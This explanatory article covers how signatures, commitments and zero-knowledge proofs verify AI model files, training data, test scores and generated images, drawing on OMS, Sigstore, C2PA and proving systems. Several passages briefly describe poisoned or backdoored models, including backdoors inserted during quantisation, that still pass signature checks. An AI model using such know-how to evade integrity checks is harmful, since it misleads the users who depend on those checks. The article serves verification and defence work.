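# Digital signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI models, data and outputs

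## What does it mean to verify an AI model, and what do the three tools do?

Verifying an AI model means checking a claim about it without having to trust whoever makes the claim. The claim may concern the model file, the data used to train it, its score on a test or a single answer it gave. Three cryptographic tools can help: digital signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Signatures are already in everyday use, and every web browser checks some when it opens a secure page. The idea of a zero-knowledge proof is nearly as old as that of a digital signature, but proofs about large language models are recent and still take a lot of computation.

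The *weights* of a model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A *training step* slightly adjusts those numbers so that the model does a little better on a batch of examples, and training consists of many such steps. *Inference* means running the finished model on an input. A *token* is the unit of text, a word or a piece of one, that a language model reads and writes. An *artefact* is any file or record produced in this process, such as a dataset, a set of weights, a test result or an answer.

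### Four doubts

Suppose a hospital downloads the weights of a free model from a public website. Someone who broke into the site could have changed a small share of the weights, and the altered file would load and run much as before. The hospital wants to know whether it has the file the developer released.

Most people never see a model's weights. They send text to a provider's server through an API (the interface through which programs send requests) and get text back. The provider may have advertised one model and run another, which is called *model substitution*, because a smaller model costs less to run (Qu, Sun and colleagues, *zkGPT*). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists subtler ways to save money, such as storing the weights at lower numerical precision, skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting the budget for reasoning, or returning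 a stored answer to a similar earlier question. A user can't detect these changes from one competent reply. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

A developer may also claim that it trained a model only on licensed text, or that it kept the questions of a well-known exam out of the training set. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a commercial case in which a customer pays a contractor to train a model and wants to know that the contractor used the agreed data and procedure.

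The last doubt concerns published scores. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) observe in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that when the weights are secret, outsiders have to trust the developer's test results. Outsiders could pay to repeat the test through the API, but if the new score differed, they couldn't tell whether the developer had misreported the old one or had since substituted a different model.

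### Where it came from, whether it was computed, whether it is any good

The hospital's doubt is about *provenance*, meaning where an artefact came from and who or what changed it on the way. The API user's doubt is mainly about *correctness*, in the narrow sense of whether the output results from running the stated program on the stated inputs. Claims about training data and test scores raise both questions. For training data, the provenance question is whether the publisher supplied these texts, and the correctness question is whether the training run used them and nothing else.

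The two halves need different evidence, and it is easy to pass off evidence for one as evidence for the other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division, between "data integrity" and "computational integrity", and uses a weather report to illustrate the limits of data integrity. Cryptography can show that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a developer could prove that it trained a model on a certain collection of medical scans even if the scans were fake. Or every scan could carry a genuine signature from the machine that took it, but the developer could have trained the model on something else.

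Neither property shows that the model is good or safe. Signing a model doesn't remove a hidden flaw, and a proof that an answer came from a particular model can be valid even if the answer is harmful. Balan and colleagues concede that a model may be biased even when a proof of training shows that its developer followed the procedure. Cryptographers also build proofs of fairness, but these establish only that a particular formula, applied to a particular model, gave a result within stated limits. Statisticians, lawyers and the people affected still have to judge whether the formula captures what people mean by fairness, and whether a safety test with a proven score captures what they mean by safety.

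### Hashes and digital signatures

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length digest of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but finding two that do is computationally infeasible. In practice, a digest therefore identifies one file. The hospital can compute the digest of its download and compare it with the one on the developer's own site. If even one weight has been altered, the digests will differ. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the reference digest, because an intruder who can edit both the weights and the page that lists the digest can make the two match.

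A *digital signature* deals with that weakness. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits that exact file. Signers usually sign the file's digest instead, which has the same effect.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set the security standard that cryptographers still use for signatures. They let the attacker ask the real signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The scheme is secure only if the attacker still can't produce a valid signature on any new message, even a meaningless one. Cryptographers call this *unforgeability under chosen-message attack*. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest justify giving the attacker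 this much power with the example of a notary, who must sign more or less whatever people bring in. A provider that signs every answer from its API is in the same position, because strangers write the prompts and so strongly influence what it signs.

According to the same paper, passing along a genuine signature is not forgery. If a developer signed last year's weights and someone now offers them as this year's model, the signature will still verify.

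A signature is useful only if the checker has the signer's real public key, the signer has kept the private key secret, and the checker has reason to trust the signer. The hospital already trusts the developer and fears only tampering in transit, so a signature meets its needs. The API user, however, doubts the provider itself, and Song objects that a signed receipt naming the model that produced an answer is only the provider's own claim. A chip can sign in the provider's place, but the user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

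### Commitments

A *commitment* is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. One party publishes a short value that fixes some data, and later "opens" it by revealing the data and anything else needed to check the match. A commitment must be *binding*, meaning that the party can't open it to different data, and *hiding*, meaning that no one can learn anything about the data from the value before the opening.

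A plain hash binds the committer to a file but doesn't reliably hide its contents. Anyone can hash a guess and compare the result, and a short list of yes/no test answers is easy to guess. The committer can prevent this by hashing the file together with a long random value and keeping that value secret until they open the commitment.

Suppose a developer commits to its weights on Monday, and a testing body announces its questions on Tuesday. If the developer then trains a second model on those questions, it cannot pass that model off as the one it committed to. Making the commitment did not require it to show anyone its weights. Refinements such as Merkle trees and polynomial commitments let someone reveal a single piece of the committed data and keep the rest hidden.

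Commitments are appealing because they are binding even if nobody trusts the committer. People do need to trust that the place where a commitment is published shows everyone the same value with a reliable date. Otherwise, the developer could show one commitment to the testing body and another to its customers. A commitment also doesn't prove that the committed data is what the developer claims. A developer can commit to a file of random numbers, or commit to a good model and serve a bad one. Linking the committed data to real-world events requires another tool.

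### Zero-knowledge proofs

Here there are two roles. The *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the *verifier* checks. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the standard AI case compactly. A user sends an input $x$, the provider holds secret weights $\theta$ and returns an answer $\hat{y}$, and the claim is that

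$$f_\theta(x) = \hat{y},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with those weights. The user sees $x$ and $\hat{y}$ and never learns $\theta$. If the provider committed to $\theta$ beforehand, the claim becomes much stronger: this answer came from the very weights in the envelope.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced and defined such proofs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, except with a tiny probability. *Soundness* means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, whatever it does, except with a tiny probability. In both cases, the probability of error must eventually fall below $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$ as the input length $n$ grows. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Everything it sees during the exchange must be something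 it could have generated by itself, in reasonable time, knowing only that the claim was true.

An example from their paper shows how someone can be convinced of a claim without seeing the evidence. The prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number squared leaves remainder $y$ when divided by $x$. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the prover a random square, and on tails it sends a random square multiplied by $y$. The prover must then say which way the coin fell. If the claim is true, the tails numbers are never squares, so a prover who can recognise squares gets every flip right. If the claim is false, the heads and tails numbers look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. The probability of guessing 40 flips correctly is $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion.

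That protocol is sound, but it may not be zero-knowledge. A dishonest verifier could ignore the coin and send the number 42. The prover's reply would reveal whether 42 is a square modulo $x$, which the verifier may have had no practical way to find out. The definition therefore requires that nothing leak even to a verifier that breaks the rules, and the paper gives a more careful protocol that meets this requirement.

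Proofs about AI systems can also be sound without hiding secrets. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for proving language-model inference whose proofs of correctness expose some intermediate values of the computation. This does no harm if the model's weights are public, but *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights. Allen and colleagues complain that people often apply the label "ZK" to proofs that are merely short, so it is worth asking whether a product with that label also hides the secret data.

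Strictly speaking, a *proof* is sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against one with limited computing power. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) explains that convincing arguments for false claims may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing power. The short proofs people build for AI models are arguments in this sense, though nearly everyone calls them proofs. Schemes can also be *interactive*, like the coin game, where the two sides exchange messages, or *non-interactive*, where the prover sends a single message. A non-interactive scheme suits a provider with millions of users because anyone can check the same message at any time. A *SNARK* is a non-interactive argument that is also short and quick to check, and a *zkSNARK* is a SNARK that also hides the secret inputs.

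(The "K" in SNARK stands for knowledge, and it matters more than it seems to. Because many files share any given digest, the bare claim "there exist weights with this digest that yield this answer" might well be true of any answer at all. The proof has to establish that the provider actually *has* such weights.)

In the original interactive setting, the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses. In modern non-interactive schemes, the user relies on a mathematical problem being hard, on the checking software being correct and, in some schemes, on whoever generated the public parameters at the start. The user also has to check what claim the proof covers, because it may differ from the advertised one. For example, FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks its words without randomness.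 According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), answers from an ordinary server, which does neither, could differ from what the proof covers.

### What they cost

Signing and hashing take very little computation by the standards of AI, but proving takes far more. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years to prove even very short computations. By Anthropic's own measurements, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, at about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). That is much faster than those early implementations, but it still takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. The table's proof figures are for FlashProve, as Help Net Security reports them. Other designs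 make different trade-offs between proof size, proving time and checking time.

| Tool | What it binds | What it hides | What it proves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A digest to one exact file | Nothing reliably | The file in hand matches the digest | One pass over the file |
| Digital signature | A key to one exact file | Nothing | The key's holder approved these bytes | A fraction of a second, plus the hash |
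| Commitment | The committer to one set of data | The data, until opening | On opening, that the data are the original ones | One pass over the file in simple schemes; 39 minutes, once per model, for FlashProve's commitment to the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An output to a stated program, its inputs and the committed weights | The secret inputs, such as weights (in FlashProve, not the model's architecture) | The output results from that computation | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time; about 19 MB and 17 seconds of checking for a 1,024-token request |

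## What does a signature on a model prove?

A valid signature on a model proves that whoever controls a specific private key or login account approved a specific set of files. It is not evidence that the developer trained the model carefully or described it honestly.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size.

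### From files to a signature

A large model is rarely a single file. The developer usually splits the weights into pieces called *shards* and ships them with a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and other small files. Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their models, recommends shards of about 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). OMS covers the whole collection with one signature:

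1. A signing program computes the hash of every file.
2. It writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's name with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into an *in-toto statement*. In-toto is a general format for claims about software, and the statement leaves room for further claims about the listed files.
4. It signs the statement and places both in an *envelope*, so that there is one file to keep instead of two.
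5. It stores the envelope in a *Sigstore bundle*, along with the certificate or other material that a user will need to check the signature. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and OMS borrows its file format.

The bundle sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files untouched. For a model with eight shards, the manifest inside might begin like this, with the digests shortened:

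```
config.json                        5e0c…a1
tokenizer.json                     b7f2…09
model-00001-of-00008.safetensors   91d4…3c
model-00002-of-00008.safetensors   0a6b…e7
```

If a developer instead signed all the files as one block, changing the configuration file would mean hashing hundreds of gigabytes again, and a user who wanted only some of the files would have to download them all before checking any. Signing each file separately would let someone combine genuine files from different releases, each with a valid signature, into a model that the developer never put together, as Red Hat also points out. With a manifest, computers can hash the files in parallel, and the single signature still fixes which files belong together. Any edit requires a new signature, but only the edited file needs hashing again.

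The signature covers only what the manifest lists, and the signer can leave files out. Sigstore's documentation shows how to skip a README file, which does little harm, but skipping the templates that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model is more dangerous. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through these templates when the publisher has signed only the weights or a packaged program. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

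### Keys and logins

Traditionally, a publisher signs with a key pair that it keeps for years. Users may get the public key directly or in a *certificate*, a signed statement that the key belongs to a named person or organisation. OMS supports both, as well as keys held in special hardware.

Long-lived keys cause trouble even when nobody steals them. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues checked signatures on Maven Central and PyPI, the main public collections of Java and Python packages. Problems with public keys, such as expired keys or keys that nobody could find, accounted for over 99% of the failures in 2023.

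Sigstore's alternative is called *keyless* signing, although it does use a key. The signer logs in through an existing account, for example with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the login service issues a short-lived token that identifies them. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the token and issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program then records the signature in Rekor, a *transparency log*, which is a public record where people can add entries but nobody can change old ones without being detected. An automated training job can follow the same steps under its own identity.

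The bundle contains the certificate, the time of the log entry and a proof that the entry is in the log. A user can therefore check the signature years later and confirm from the logged time that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.

Rekor can expose misuse, but it doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad model. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log, provided it watches for such entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives this kind of detection as a reason for having the log.

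### A tampered shard and a poisoned model

Suppose the hospital downloads the eight-shard model from a website controlled by an intruder, who has replaced the fifth shard. The hospital's program opens the bundle and envelope, checks that the signature fits the statement and comes from the developer, and takes out the manifest. Then it hashes the files on the hospital's disk and compares each digest with the one listed in the manifest. The fifth shard's digest doesn't match, so the check fails. Red Hat ran a small version of this test by signing an IBM model, deleting its configuration file and checking again. The program reported a signature mismatch.

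The intruder could put the new shard's digest into the manifest, but the developer's signature would then no longer verify. If the intruder signed the edited manifest themselves, that signature would be valid, and the hospital would catch it only because it was not the developer's.

Suppose someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data, so that the model gives dangerous advice whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer doesn't notice, hashes the finished files and signs them. Every digest matches and the signature is genuine, so the hospital's program accepts the model.

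Google's (2025) guarantee for signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, cites a well-known precedent from ordinary software, the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it carried a valid signature. Pearcy concludes that users should scan models as well as check signatures. HiddenLayer, which published the article, sells a scanner, but the example still supports this conclusion. Scanning has limits too, since cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no practical test would find.

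The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), treats a signature as a way of holding the signer accountable for a claim. The claim may be that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it or that it reached a certain test score. Anyone who trusts the signer can rely on the claim, and a signer caught lying loses that trust. But a signed test score still depends on the signer's word, as do the longer chains of signed claims that frameworks such as SLSA organise and C2PA's signed records for images and video.

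### Copies that the developer never signed

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a *quantised* copy, in which smaller integers replace the original floating-point numbers. Usually someone other than the developer makes this copy. The developer's signature doesn't cover it, because quantising changes every digest of the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each round of further training or quantisation requires new hashes and a new signature.

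The person who quantised the model could sign the result, but that signature wouldn't link it to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who hides a backdoor while quantising can still produce a valid signature. To link the copy to the signed original, a user has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

Liu and Tsai examined how often publishers record enough information to rebuild a model file exactly. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, 198 contained model files. None of the 198 recorded all the details needed, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler or the type of processor.

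These details matter because compilers handle arithmetic differently. Some combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round twice. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Two honest people can therefore quantise the same model and get different hashes.

The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. They matched one using only the information on the model's web page. After they set the compiler's rounding behaviour and copied the exact precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven on a machine with a standard PC processor. One compiler setting made the results agree across the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they assessed. An exact rebuild still wouldn't help if the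 original weights were malicious, because correct quantisation would preserve the flaw.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA began signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). The signing software reached version 1.0 on 4 April, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the OMS specification followed on 25 June. Pearcy reports that by late July Google was testing signatures on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. CoSAI approved its guidance on 29 September. Version 1.1.1 of the software came out in October, still labelled "Alpha". IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental.

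NVIDIA signs models with its own certificate just before publication. One of the models with a "Signed" badge in the catalogue is Meta's Llama 3.1. By signing it, NVIDIA vouches for its own copy, and a user who wants Meta's assurance would need a signature from Meta. Sigstore has suggested that model sites could also sign unsigned models when people upload them. Such a signature could reveal tampering that happened after the upload but not before it.

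Hugging Face has a different, older feature that lets developers sign *commits*, the individual changes they make to a model's files. The site marks commits whose signatures it has verified. A signed commit shows who made that change, but the changes before and after it may be unsigned. An OMS bundle is an ordinary file, so developers can also upload one alongside a model without special support from the site. It is unclear whether Hugging Face now checks these bundles.

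Nobody seems to have published a count of public models with OMS signatures. The available figures are for signed commits and predate OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model collections on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted about 1,240 signed commits among the 2.02 million made on the site in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures passed Hugging Face's check.

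Maven Central, a software repository, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, although only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Signing rates on the other sites were 1% or less. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signing did not rise after well-publicised attacks or new security standards, but it did change around the time a site changed its own policy. If models follow the same pattern, a requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing more than another set of guidelines would.

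A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers do sign models, citing NVIDIA as its example, but that checks at the point where a model goes into service are still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that adds the check automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, but only for programs that an administrator has labelled. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found developers writing ordinary code that loaded models without checking the models' identity or integrity.

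CoSAI advises users to verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it, in case someone has altered the files on disk in the meantime.

### Stolen keys, false names and old versions

Someone who steals a private key can sign any model in its owner's name until users learn to reject that key. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it makes the login account a target. It also relies on Sigstore's software being correct. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen login token into permanent permission to sign.

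Without stealing anything, anyone can open an account with a name that resembles a developer's and use it to produce valid signatures. The signing software can sign with its default settings, but according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verification has no sensible defaults because the user has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions give the exact email address and login service to check for. The login service matters because a careless or dishonest one might confirm that a user owns an address that belongs to someone else.

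Certificates need similar care. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or got it from another source, would notice the change.

An old signature still verifies after the developer has replaced the model. In a *rollback* attack, a malicious website exploits this by offering the old version in place of the new one, for example after version 1 turns out to leak private data. The log entry shows when the developer signed version 1, but not that a newer version exists. The hospital has to get the digest of the current release from the developer or refuse signatures made before a certain date.

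The signatures themselves may eventually stop being secure. The keys in Sigstore's instructions are elliptic-curve keys, and someone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and forge signatures. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published *post-quantum* signature standards, designed to resist these machines, but the instructions for version 1.1.1 don't mention them. Quantum computers pose much less of a threat to hashes, so a publisher could sign its existing manifests with a new kind of key without hashing the weights again. It would need to do this before such a computer existed, because after that a user looking at an old elliptic-curve signature would need independent evidence that it wasn't a recent forgery.

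### Models that nobody signed

An unsigned model's weights may still show which model it was derived from. In April 2026 Cisco released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that estimates whether two models share a common origin. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit first compares the models' configurations, which is enough to settle many cases. If it isn't, the kit computes five measures from the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. One measure compares weight values in corresponding layers, which show almost no correlation between independently trained models. Another compares how each model's numerical representations of tokens relate to one another, a pattern that persists through further training.

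Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. Cisco reports that the kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, including every ordinary case of further training or quantisation. The four pairs it got wrong involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. The kit can also search for a model's likely ancestors in a database of about 150 base models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models in all.

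This is statistical evidence, and the error rate depends on which models people test. Forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible for any model, but Cisco's benchmark provides no comparable assurance against someone who deliberately changes the weights to hide their origin. The kit also tests for a looser match than the hospital needs. If an intruder gave the developer's model a little extra training to plant a backdoor, the altered copy would probably still score as a close relative of the original.

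## How can signatures trace training data and generated media?

Unlike a finished model, whose files stay the same after the developer signs them, a photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a news site and a dataset before a model learns from it, and most of these steps alter the file. The main standard for recording this history is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Awan and Collomosse report in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) that cameras such as the Leica M11-P and Nikon Z9 attach C2PA records to pictures at capture. Recent Google Pixel phones do the same, and ChatGPT and Gemini attach the records to images they generate.

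### The parts of a manifest

C2PA calls the record a *manifest*, or a *Content Credential* when addressing the public. It contains *assertions*, which are single statements about the file, such as the camera model, the location or the fact that someone cropped the picture. The signer may make an assertion itself or gather it from elsewhere. A *claim* lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the device or program that writes the claim signs it. Someone can later delete a sensitive assertion, such as a photographer's location in a war zone, without invalidating the signature. The deleted assertion's hash stays in the claim and shows that something was removed.

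The manifest also has to be tied to the picture. A *hard binding* is a hash of the file or part of it. Saving the picture in another format breaks this binding, even if the picture looks the same. A *soft binding* is either an invisible watermark or a *fingerprint*, a value computed from the picture's visible content so that near-copies can be matched to it. Soft bindings survive more changes to the file but prove less, because different pictures can have the same fingerprint and an attacker can create such a match.

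If someone makes a new file from older ones, the new file's manifest lists them as *ingredients*. Those files may have manifests that list their own ingredients, so a reader can trace the history back through a branching graph.

### From a camera to a training set

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture, and the camera creates and signs a manifest containing the camera's details, perhaps its GPS position, and a hash of the picture. Anyone who relies on this signature is trusting the camera's manufacturer to have protected the private key and built a camera that records these details correctly, as well as the certificate authorities on a list that C2PA maintains. The signature belongs to the maker of the hardware or software, so the photographer has not vouched for anything yet. A companion specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a named person add proof that they control a particular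 digital identity and state their role in making the picture.

A picture editor then crops the photograph. The new file no longer matches the hash that the camera signed, so the editing program writes a second manifest that lists the original as an ingredient and records the crop, and signs the result. The camera's signature is still valid, but it applies to the original, which readers don't have. They have to trust the editing program for the connection between the two pictures.

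Next, a company puts the cropped picture into a dataset with a million others. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a top-level credential for the whole collection, which can either include each file as an ingredient or list the files' addresses and hashes. The hashes reveal any later change to the files. Readers have to trust the company about where it got the files and whether it had permission.

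Finally, a developer trains a model and names the dataset as an ingredient in the model's credential. Readers have to trust the developer's claim that the model was trained only on this dataset. Balan and colleagues also point out that current methods can't fully verify the cleaning and conversion that turn raw files into training data.

### C2PA's advice for datasets and models

Most machine-learning datasets are text or binary files, which have no room for a manifest as an image file does. C2PA recommends keeping the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's address and hash. A language model's training set may have trillions of items, so a list with one hash per item would be long. A Merkle tree can reduce the list to a single hash.

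C2PA also suggests separate credentials for the portions of the data used for training, testing and evaluation. An attacker can poison a model without altering any individual item, by changing how the data is divided or the order in which it is fed to the model. According to C2PA, the credentials would let people check statistically that the portions resemble one another and that nobody cherry-picked them. Only people with access to the data can run this check, since hashes reveal nothing about what the items have in common.

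A model's credential works much like the OMS signature on a set of weights, but it can record more about the model's ancestry. For a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose), the ingredients are the base model and the extra dataset. Developers can also give each saved stage of a long training run its own credential, naming the stage before it, so that users can trace different releases to a common ancestor. Another assertion lets the owner of a file or model state whether others may use it for training, but it can't enforce that choice.

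### From a model to a generated image

When a provider's model generates an image, the provider can attach a manifest that labels the image `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. The manifest can include the prompt and a reference to the model's own credential, which a viewer can use to look up the training data. Together, these records link the image to its training data, but the viewer has to trust each signer's claims, including the provider's claim about which model it ran.

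Some providers also add a watermark. Google, for example, uses SynthID to add a signal that people can't perceive to the images, video and music its generators produce (*Dream machine*, 2026). None of these measures apply to someone who runs a free model on their own computer and chooses not to label its output.

### Proving a crop

Re-signing after every edit requires each editing program to have a signing key. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, consider this especially fragile for open-source and consumer software, where it is hard to keep a key secure. Someone who extracted the key could sign a fabricated picture as a crop of a genuine one. According to *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025), the planned JPEG Trust standard has the same weakness because it also assumes an honest editor.

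With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust the editor. The editor publishes the edited picture $I_T$ and proves that they have an original $I$ and a camera signature $\sigma$ such that

$$I_T = T(I) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vrfy}(vk, I, \sigma) = 1.$$

Here $T$ is the edit, which is public, and $\mathrm{Vrfy}$ is the ordinary signature check with the camera's public key $vk$. Readers learn that the picture is a crop of a photo the camera signed, but they don't see what the editor cut out.

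The edit itself is fairly easy to prove. A digital picture is a list of numbers. Cropping keeps some of them and drops the rest, and whiting out a face replaces some with a constant. Both edits have the form $I_T = A \cdot I + e$, where $I$ is the original picture, $I_T$ is the edited one, the matrix $A$ selects the numbers to keep, and $e$ adds any fixed values. Several such edits in a row combine into one edit of the same form, so a single proof can cover them all.

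Converting a picture to greyscale takes more care because it involves rounding, so $e$ contains the rounding error for every pixel. An earlier system, VerITAS, makes these errors public. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could combine them with the grey picture to reconstruct the colour original quite accurately. Their system hides the errors in a commitment and proves only that each one is small.

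Most of the difficulty comes from the signature. Cameras sign a hash of the picture, so the editor has to prove that they know a file with that hash. Proving this for a 90-megabyte picture takes too much computation to be practical with a standard hash such as SHA-256.

Early systems could prove edits only to tiny images. PhotoProof needed 306 seconds to prove an edit to an image of 128 by 128 pixels, after 367 seconds spent generating keys, according to Balan and colleagues. They credit *ZK-IMG* (2022) with a hundredfold speed-up, which made high-definition images of about one megapixel feasible. VerITAS, which Datta, Chen and Boneh published in 2025, reached 30 megapixels, about the resolution of a professional camera. Proving knowledge of the hashed data took 10.25 minutes for only one of the three colour channels, and proving a conversion to grey took another 3.4 minutes. The proofs used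 between 75 and 120 gigabytes of memory.

HyperVerITAS can do the job on a laptop. Greiner and colleagues compared it with VerITAS and two other recent systems, VIMz and TilesProof-MT, on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory. Each system had to prove that a picture was half of a larger, signed one. These are their results for a 33-megapixel original:

| System | Time to prove | Memory | Time to check | Size of proof |
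|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | Just under 7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9 GB | Half a second | 11 KB |
| VerITAS | Ran out of memory above 4 megapixels | – | – | – |

The HyperVerITAS proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed original, which is about 100 megabytes, so it is too large for a news site to send with every picture. Another version of HyperVerITAS produces proofs of about 50 kilobytes, but it ran out of memory on pictures larger than 8 megapixels. VIMz looks more suitable for publishing because an editor makes a proof once and thousands of readers may check it, although two hours is a long time to delay a breaking story.

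HyperVerITAS also needs the camera to sign a different kind of hash, one designed to be easy to prove things about, so it doesn't work with photographs already signed using a standard hash. Greiner and colleagues think it reasonable to expect manufacturers to adopt the new hash because Sony and Leica are already building signatures into their cameras. That may be optimistic, since it is easier for a manufacturer to adopt an industry standard than to depart from it. AI providers have more freedom because they control the servers that sign their images. A server could sign a polynomial commitment to the image instead of a hash, which takes about four seconds and removes the most computationally demanding part of any later proof.

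Narrower tools may be enough for some newsrooms. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* proposes signatures that stay valid after an image is cropped, without needing a zero-knowledge proof. Balan and colleagues cite a system by Ko and colleagues for blacking out parts of a picture. It makes and checks proofs for ultra-high-definition images in under a second each.

An editor may also want to prove something about a picture before anyone is allowed to see it. *ZK-IMG* gives the example of the photograph of President Obama in the White House Situation Room during Operation Neptune Spear. The White House could have published hashes of the original and edited pictures that day, along with the camera's signature and a proof of the edit. When it later released the edited picture, anyone could have confirmed that the picture existed on that day.

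Proofs about the manifest's contents take much less computation than proofs about pixels. Awan and Collomosse replaced a photograph's exact location with a proof that it lay within a chosen distance of a public landmark. The proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check, and occupied 768 bytes. It uses an approximate distance formula, which was off by no more than 36 metres in 99% of tests at city scale. They stored the proof in a custom assertion because C2PA has no standard type for one. It is also unclear whether the proof is tied to the original location. Awan and Collomosse rely on the hash left in the camera's claim to make that connection, but their formal definition covers only a new commitment to a location and doesn't require it to match that hash.

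### Lost credentials and staged scenes

Many social media sites strip C2PA metadata from uploaded pictures, according to Awan and Collomosse. A picture without a credential may therefore be a genuine photograph that someone posted online. A watermark or fingerprint can help find the lost manifest in a database, but attackers can remove a watermark or copy it onto a different picture. If they copy it, the search returns a genuine record for the wrong image. They can also replace a manifest with one that has altered assertions, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns. *Dream machine* reports that even when a credential survives, platforms do not consistently let people inspect it.

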